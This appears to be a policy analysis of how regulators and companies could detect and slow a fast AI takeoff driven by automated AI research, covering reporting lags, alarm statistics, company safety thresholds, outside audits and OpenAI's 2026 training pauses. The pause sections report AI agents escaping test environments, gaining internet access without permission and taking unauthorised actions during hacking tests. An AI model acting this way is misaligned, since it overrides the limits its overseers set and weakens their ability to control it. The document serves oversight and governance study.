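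Both sides could write down in advance which results would change their minds. But the most informative results would show how well AI can choose research directions, and Toner and colleagues warn that these may arrive only shortly before full automation.

### What quarterly reports would show

In the accelerating case from earlier, software efficiency doubles nine times in about 17 months. Suppose the company reports its efficiency growth every quarter, and each report reaches a regulator six weeks after the quarter ends. If each doubling took 4.5 months, every report would show 59% growth.

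| Quarter | Growth in efficiency | Report arrives | Time left until the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | Month 4.5 | 12.8 months |
| Second | 70% | Month 7.5 | 9.8 months |
| Third | 96% | Month 10.5 | 6.8 months |
| Fourth | 150% | Month 13.5 | 3.8 months |
| Fifth | 320% | Month 16.5 | 0.8 months |

The first report looks slightly worse than normal, because progress speeds up within the first doubling and so starts below the average pace. The second could easily be a measurement error. If the regulator plans to act once efficiency more than doubles in a quarter, the fourth report is the first to qualify, and it leaves less than four months. Waiting for another such quarter to rule out a fluke would leave less than one month.

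More frequent reports would give the regulator more time. If the company reported every month on the previous three months, with a two-week delay, the regulator would learn of the same doubling in month 10.5 and have almost seven months left.

These figures assume smooth progress and perfect measurement. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same growth equation, with the same λ and β, but have improvements arrive one at a time and at random. They ask when an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it happens, could tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error.

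Progress in a few large steps gives much less warning than progress in many small ones. If each improvement makes software 1% better, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave only 1.7 months.

A real regulator would have other evidence, such as interviews and experiment logs, but unlike this observer, it would not start out knowing the normal pace of improvement or exactly how sharply progress would accelerate. Without a minimum acceleration to look for, no fixed number of observations will suffice, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady growth.

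Li and colleagues also calculate when a response would have to begin. Suppose the response takes twelve months to put in place, and improvements come as doublings. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it must start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In their example, that wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so even a response begun on the first day would have less than a 95% chance. They present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and their model leaves out limits on computing and data that could slow progress.

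### Warning signs from ecology and climate science

Scientists who study lakes, fisheries and the climate can sometimes detect an approaching tipping point without knowing where the threshold is. A system nearing a tipping point is like a ball in a bowl that is getting shallower. When the bowl is steep, the ball quickly rolls back after a knock. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return, so the effects of successive knocks build up. The ball wanders further from the middle, and each position is more like the one before.

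This loss of resilience is called *critical slowing down*. According to *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, its signs include slower recovery, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements). *Probabilistic early warning signals*, citing the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, notes that even a resilient ecosystem can drift towards a threshold unnoticed, which is why these signs are valuable.

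Suppose half of any disturbance to a lake remains after each week. After four weeks, 6% is left. In a second lake, where 90% remains after each week, 66% is left after four. If both lakes receive random disturbances of the same size, the variance in the second is about four times as large.

The signs are unreliable. Some systems tip without showing them, and *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show them but never tip.

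The method can also need more data than there is time to collect. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* examines the ocean currents that carry heat northwards. At the point where 50 years of data would be enough to detect the rise in the currents' variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data. Closer to the threshold, random fluctuations would on average tip the system before scientists had collected a record that long.

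A more basic problem is that the method assumes a stable state to which the system returns, like the bottom of the bowl, whereas AI capabilities keep growing. The speed of progress might have such a state, though. Below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a breakthrough leads to further improvements, but each round is smaller than the last and the pace falls back towards normal. After four rounds, 6% of the effect remains if each round is half the size of the one before, and 66% if each is 90% of the size. So if progress took longer and longer to settle after a breakthrough, the threshold could be close. The radiation in a nuclear pile also takes longer to level off as k approaches 1.

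In practice, the method would have too few observations. With a generation time of six months, fifty generations would take 25 years. Companies also keep adding staff and chips, so the normal pace would be changing too. A wider spread of capability scores might result only from companies releasing fewer, larger models. The method is therefore unlikely to give a usable warning of a fast takeoff.

### What outsiders would miss

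Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so public scores lag behind internal progress. Even a constant delay would hide more as progress sped up. In the accelerating case, a company that released each improvement after three months would be 1.7 times as efficient as outsiders could infer from its public models at month 6, and 4.2 times at month 15. If it stopped releasing its best models, public scores would level off, and outsiders might mistake the start of a takeoff for a slowdown.

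Economic growth would be an even later signal. Growth can fall at first because it is expensive for customers to reorganise their work around a new technology. Economists have described this pattern for steam engines, electric dynamos and computers.

Power can also shift long before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 European states ruled large parts of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth did not clearly pick up until about 1850. Anyone who had waited for growth figures before noticing Europe's rise would have been more than a century late. The comparison with AI is loose, but it shows that a technological advantage can change who holds power without first making the world much richer.

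AI could spread much faster than steam power because customers already have the computers and internet connections needed to use it. If companies sold their best systems promptly, growth might well accelerate before people lost the ability to change the outcome. But the abilities that raise output, such as running a warehouse, may differ from those that give someone a decisive advantage, such as hacking or persuasion. So normal growth figures are no reason to think a takeoff has not begun.

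### How often would an alarm be right?

Ho and colleagues tested an automatic alarm on simulated benchmark data. Their method fits a line with one bend to the scores of the best models and signals an acceleration if the line is sufficiently steeper after the bend. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. It also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. That rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

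A false-alarm rate of 38% does not mean that 62% of alarms are correct. That share also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose an agency runs the test once a year, there is a 5% chance that a dangerous acceleration has begun, and the test catches 90% of them. The 5% and the 90% are assumptions. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, then yields:

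(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.38) ≈ 0.11

In 1,000 such years, the agency would get 45 correct alarms and 361 false ones, so only 11% of its alarms would be right. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate and the initial probability.

| Initial chance of a dangerous acceleration | 14% false alarms | 38% false alarms | 54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
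| 5% | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |

People who start with different probabilities can disagree about the same alarm without either side making a mistake. With a false alarm rate of 38%, someone who started at 1% would still think a dangerous acceleration very unlikely, while someone who started at 30% would now think it as likely as not.

A second source of evidence can help. Suppose that, after an alarm, inspectors examine the company's internal records, and that they recognise 80% of real accelerations and wrongly report an acceleration in 5% of other cases. If they confirm the alarm, the probability that the acceleration is real rises from 11% to about 67%. This works only if the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated to those of the original test. Another index built from the same benchmarks would repeat many of the same errors.

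An alarm can also detect a real acceleration that doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Ho and colleagues applied their method to real scores and found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the twofold increase they were looking for. A slightly lower threshold would have set off the alarm, but no fast takeoff followed.

### Warnings that people see and ignore

If eight or nine of every ten alarms were false, officials would probably learn to ignore them. Some people hope that a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to make governments act before something worse happens, would be more persuasive.

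Even a major disaster may not prompt governments to prepare for the next one. COVID-19 caused an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air before the next pandemic. A disaster involving AI would also have to be recognised as one. A virus that someone designed with an AI system's help might carry no trace of that help, and scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

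AI agents were clearly responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, but it caused nothing like the fuel shortages and panic buying that followed the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. If incidents get worse gradually, people may get used to each new level and never see any single event as serious enough to require a response.

Governments and companies might also respond to a warning by building more AI. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own coding agent had done most of the work. The company argued that the same abilities the hackers had misused made its models crucial for defence. That may be true, but this reasoning turns a warning about AI into a reason to keep developing it.

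A fast takeoff might produce no warning shot if the AI systems did no visible harm until it was too late to stop them. Even a serious incident could come at the wrong time. A pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks might keep governments fully occupied for months while AI research continued in data centres unaffected by the crisis.

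## What monitoring and triggers exist today?

Officials are less likely to ignore a warning if someone has decided in advance what action it requires. A trigger does this by tying a stated action to a particular value of an indicator. As of December 2026, AI companies have written the main triggers for AI research automation themselves and can rewrite them. The law mostly requires companies to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents.

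### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if either its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress becomes twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much to research. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend look likely to lead to further acceleration.

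Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. In the policy's own example, training compute triples in a normal year and so does algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' worth of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold:

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three years of efficiency gains in one year. Cotra calculates that if labour and computing for experiments matter equally, tripling the speed of research on the same chips requires about nine times as much labour. By the same reasoning, doubling researchers' productivity would at first speed up efficiency gains by 41% and overall progress by only 21%.

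The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. An April revision clarified that Anthropic meant doubling the rate of overall progress, which is far more demanding than doubling productivity.

The July revision also addressed the case where AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but ideas get harder to find just as quickly, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend would then be more likely to continue than to accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway progress. But AI could then take over most of the company's research, with people understanding less and less of it, before either condition applied.

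Earlier versions of the policy had a lower threshold, for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. The current policy has no such threshold, although it suggests that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure might be sensible.

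If Anthropic crosses the current threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. None of these measures requires it to pause development, whereas the first version of the policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

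The current policy commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its close competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the policy still requires no delay in a close race between careless companies, which is when a delay may be needed most.

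In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but METR later questioned this. The pace can double without self-sustaining acceleration, so the threshold is better understood as an early warning.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is in effect a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

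OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what those safeguards should be.

The speed test for Critical could produce a result very late. In the accelerating case from earlier, progress reaches five times its original pace after about 15 months. Three months of confirmation would then end after the ninth doubling, which comes at about 17 months. The test for a superhuman scientist might give an earlier warning, but OpenAI gives no criterion for it, as the critical essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. The essay also objects that the framework never defines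 the safeguards that Critical requires.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite made gradual change harder to see from outside. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and now assesses only whether a model reaches High or Critical. Its tests still provide some detail. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can solve, though it may take them hours or days.

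OpenAI has acted on a threshold in another field, hacking. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, and the company paused some of its training. In a separate notice, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level. Neither announcement said that a self-improvement threshold had been reached, but they show that a company will sometimes act before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold.

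The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The first applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The second applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework recommends stronger protection against theft at each level, and the September version added safety reviews before large internal deployments. In October 2026, the company found that AI had not significantly changed its pace, which suggests that it has not reached the first level.

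| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Threshold for AI research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman scientist, or a fivefold pace for several months | Substantially faster AI progress, or full automation of any AI research team |
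| Main evidence | Capability trends, research tasks, staff reports | Research and coding tasks | Research tasks and signs of faster progress |
| What must follow | Logging, security projects, behaviour tests, outside review; delay only in some competitive situations | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development | Stronger security, and safety reviews that include large internal deployments |
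| Status | Judged not reached in August 2026; "may imminently meet" it by the time of its stock market filing | No announcement for self-improvement in the August 2026 notices | Not reached for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025; no significant speed-up by October 2026 |
| Main change in wording | Lower threshold removed; doubling now refers to overall progress | Low and medium levels removed | Internal deployments added to safety reviews |

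All three companies' definitions combine a test of what AI can do with a test of how fast progress has become. But a model could reach OpenAI's High level long before it met Anthropic's definition, so if both companies announced that a model had met their threshold, the two announcements might mean quite different things.

The companies also publish much more than they act on. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its automation metrics would lead it to limit anything. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic could therefore rise from 26% to 60% without any rule requiring a response.

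### Who checks the companies?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims more than once. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic's February 2026 report had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR believed such an acceleration was under way.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The report covered models as of 15 July, including one that Anthropic used only internally and called "Model 2", according to the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

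Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They could not confirm that Anthropic's safeguards and training would keep the risk low. They also were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Limited capability is a poor long-term safeguard, and a fast takeoff could remove it within months.

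The reviewers had little evidence beyond Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they did no investigation of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Anthropic then loosened these terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential details, as it did from METR's November assessment of research speed.

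METR has tried a similar approach across the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR argued in its *June 2026 progress report* that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than checking each model when it goes on sale. A company that used AI to transform its research might not put anything on sale for months.

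Government testers have concentrated on dangers other than AI self-improvement. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested biological and hacking abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute tested hacking. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only risk category OpenAI tracked that had no outside tester. The institutes still have relevant experience. The UK institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its hacking tests. Inspectors of automated research would need to recognise this kind of behaviour.

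### What must companies report by law?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The framework must address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. But the law doesn't specify any indicators of research automation, so a company can comply without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its algorithms are improving.

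New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, and like that law, it covers internal use but doesn't specify any measurements of research automation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the factors companies should consider when assessing risk, but it sets no standard way to measure that ability and no threshold that would require action. It is also unclear whether the code covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Act's duties centre on models placed on the European market.

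In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper describe three such weaknesses. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. Companies assess compliance at particular moments, while internal systems keep changing. Regulators know far less than the companies about what happens inside them. A fast takeoff would make the second weakness much worse, since an assessment that was accurate in January might describe a system several generations old by April.

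Companies have also started to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework has risk tiers for hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-improvement has no tier of its own, and OpenAI's thresholds for it remain in the Preparedness Framework.

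Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when a company has had to redefine its threshold twice in six months, but this arrangement leaves the rules most relevant to a fast takeoff in the documents that are easiest to change.

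### The US pre-release framework

The US government can see some models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system.

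Little else is public. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government tests a model's ability to do AI research or what result would lead it to intervene.

The timing is also poorly suited to a fast takeoff. If a company used a new model for research for three months before releasing it, a government with 30 days' access would first see the model two months in. It might never see a model that the company kept for internal use. The framework could catch a dangerous product, but it was not designed around when a model starts to speed up research.

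### Closing the gaps

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of indicators, covering how likely an explosion is, whether one has begun and how well people oversee the research. A common format would let a regulator compare companies and notice changes between reports.

A company's reports are only as reliable as its own measurements, so someone has to check them. Chan and colleagues suggest that accredited private auditors or government bodies could evaluate AI systems before a company starts using them internally. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal for governments to license private organisations to verify companies' compliance. They also describe four audit levels. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff.

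Supervisors could also work inside the companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest banks. A resident supervisor would see changes in research practice as they happened, whereas relying on a quarterly report could leave less than four months to respond in the accelerating case. In September 2026, Amodei called on every leading AI company to accept evaluators on the banking model and committed Anthropic to doing so.

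The comparison with banking has limits, because bank examiners have legal powers and decades of established practice, while supervisors of AI research would have to invent much of their method. Bodkin and colleagues note that when US banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes measures that would be useful even if research automation proves fairly harmless. It asks Congress to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and to protect whistleblowers. It also wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year and to advise senior officials directly.

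Whistleblowers matter because fewer people may have complete information about the risks. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff with ordinary clearance see a version with a few details removed. The policy also bars agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns. A law would protect people at companies that have made no such promise.

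None of this would reveal what happens in laboratories abroad. IFP therefore recommends that US intelligence agencies collect and analyse more information about foreign AI development. A government that saw only its own companies accelerating might underestimate the danger or think its lead was larger than it was.

### Do researchers understand the work?

An auditor also needs to know whether the people who approve AI's work still understand it. When Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a piece of work, a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that people can approve work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help understood it less well.

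One proposed test, a "comprehension audit", resembles a doctoral oral exam. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They need a thorough grasp of the design and how it works in practice, and a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. The required knowledge can be spread across the team.

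If the team fails the audit, work that depends on the research would stop until the team can explain that research. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything. Unlike the published automation metrics, which are only measurements, the audit would also be a trigger.

Auditors would check only a sample. Suppose a team does not understand 10% of its research. If auditors examined 20 pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure would be

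1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

With a failure rate of 2%, the chance would fall to about 33%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous change. The audit also depends on the examiner's expertise, and researchers could use AI to prepare convincing explanations beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues present the audit as a proposal, and there is no evidence yet of how well it would work in an AI company.

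### Secrecy, cost and capture

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a company had found a much better training method, publishing the evidence could speed up the race being monitored.

That is a reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator in confidence. Anthropic's own policy lets outside reviewers see almost everything in a risk report, and the company removes only what the law requires or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for METR's full November report and subpoena it if necessary. But each extra copy is another target for thieves, so a regulator would need security comparable to the company's.

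Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $600,000 of AI a year at list prices, so the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI would cover about 140 such researchers for a year. Smaller companies could find months of auditing much harder to afford. Chan and colleagues would therefore apply the strongest requirements to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some meaningful level of it. Qualified people may be scarcer than money, because anyone able to judge a leading company's research could probably also get a job there.

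This raises a serious concern about capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests of those they inspect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Comparable ties to a client might require an accountant to decline an audit.

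Anthropic's rules for formal external reviews of its risk reports exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its employees. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, most importantly about whether the July models had crossed the threshold. But it could not require Anthropic to act on that disagreement.

A government supervisor could have that authority, but could still be captured. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies they oversee, and a government may want its national champion to win. IFP warns against creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused. Rotating supervisors between companies, restricting their later employment and letting independent auditors check the same data would reduce these dangers, but lose some of the expertise that makes a resident supervisor useful.

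## Could development be slowed once the warning came?

OpenAI showed that a leading AI company can stop part of its work at short notice when it did so twice in the late summer of 2026. It paused both times because AI agents had got out of their test environments or become dangerously good at hacking. The speed of AI research did not directly prompt either pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the hack of Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many workloads involving Astra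 were still on hold.

Before work resumed, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under a new rule, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false and must stop the run if they can't.

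A month later the rule did not work as planned. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access without permission. According to *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but there was confusion over whether to pause, and staff shut the run down only after two and a half hours. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the August upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

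OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a real improvement, but it helps only after somebody gives the order.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

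OpenAI later said the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but any lost ground was hard to see from outside. By mid-November, after pauses that added up to less than four weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the best model in the world on the ECI. In a fast takeoff, the same pause would set a developer back much further. If AI research ran at twelve times its normal pace, a rival that worked through a two-week pause would gain more than five months' worth of ordinary progress.

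The pauses are also weak evidence that a company would stop in response to warning signs of a fast takeoff. OpenAI reacted to misbehaviour it could see, but a fast takeoff could happen without any. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

### What a limit would act on

Stopping all development is the bluntest way to slow the feedback loop. Most of the alternatives restrict one part of it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the fullest list of these, which relies on outside auditors with the same access as employees.

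Its simplest option is a temporary halt to all work that improves the best models. A government could order it by requiring companies to spend all their computing on serving outside customers. The companies would keep earning money but could not train anything. They could still prepare for the end of the halt, for instance by generating training data, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

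A less drastic version caps the computing available for research. Companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25%. A company that used the 25% for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

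This kind of cap shrinks the automated workforce and the number of experiments, but it doesn't change r, the returns to research effort. If the cap cut research to a tenth of its speed, nine doublings of software efficiency in the earlier accelerating case would take about 14 years instead of 17 months. The first would take almost four years and the ninth five months. Most of the extra time would therefore come early, while the systems were still fairly weak. AI Futures Project sees this as a serious drawback, because time is most valuable late in a takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

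An age limit would instead lengthen the generation time, by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the accelerating case, suppose the company could keep using the system that first automated its research but had to wait nine months before using each successor. Efficiency would then rise about 4.3-fold, instead of 512-fold, in the time the nine doublings would otherwise have taken. With the weaker feedback of the decelerating case, the rule would reduce the gain over the same period from 9.6-fold to 4.5-fold.

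The age limit has a large effect if a fast takeoff is under way and a modest one if it isn't, which should make it easier for sceptics to accept. The public could also use a model before the company used it for research, reversing the usual order. The auditors would find it hard to decide what counts as AI research.

Governments could also attach conditions to each step up in capability, such as evidence that people can still monitor the new system. AI Futures Project's most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause an irreversible disaster in the coming months. As an example, it works out a ceiling of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies over an eighteen-month takeoff. That is 54 company-months, and the total risk is

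1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The group acknowledges that this figure is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group argues that an unrestrained takeoff might be worse, at 75% in the same example. These probabilities are guesses, and a regulator enforcing them would face constant argument over every one.

The last approach caps how much capability may grow in a given period and lets companies choose how to comply. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits of this kind. The act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time all nine doublings in the accelerating case would be over.

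| Limit | Part of the loop it restricts | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halting particular workloads | Training new models, or running automated research | Human research, and cheaper ways to run old models |
| Cap on computing for research | Size of the AI workforce and number of experiments | Acceleration, at a lower speed |
| Age limit for models used in research | Generation time | Training of better models for customers |
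| Conditions for each step up | The move from better methods to a more capable system | Discovery of methods that nobody has yet used |
| Cap on capability growth per period | The capability that each round adds | Anything the chosen measure misses |

### The dispute over perplexity

A limit on capability needs a measure that companies can't easily dispute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a model's perplexity after its main training and before reinforcement learning. Perplexity shows how well the model predicts text.

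A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it always gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. With a probability of one quarter the perplexity is 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Formally,

perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is the average of −ln p, and p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better for both.

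Unlike a benchmark, this measure does not saturate easily, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores to start the discussion, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Companies would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, and expects current methods of checking models to get worse around then.

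Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made this a general principle on 30 November. In the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

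Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

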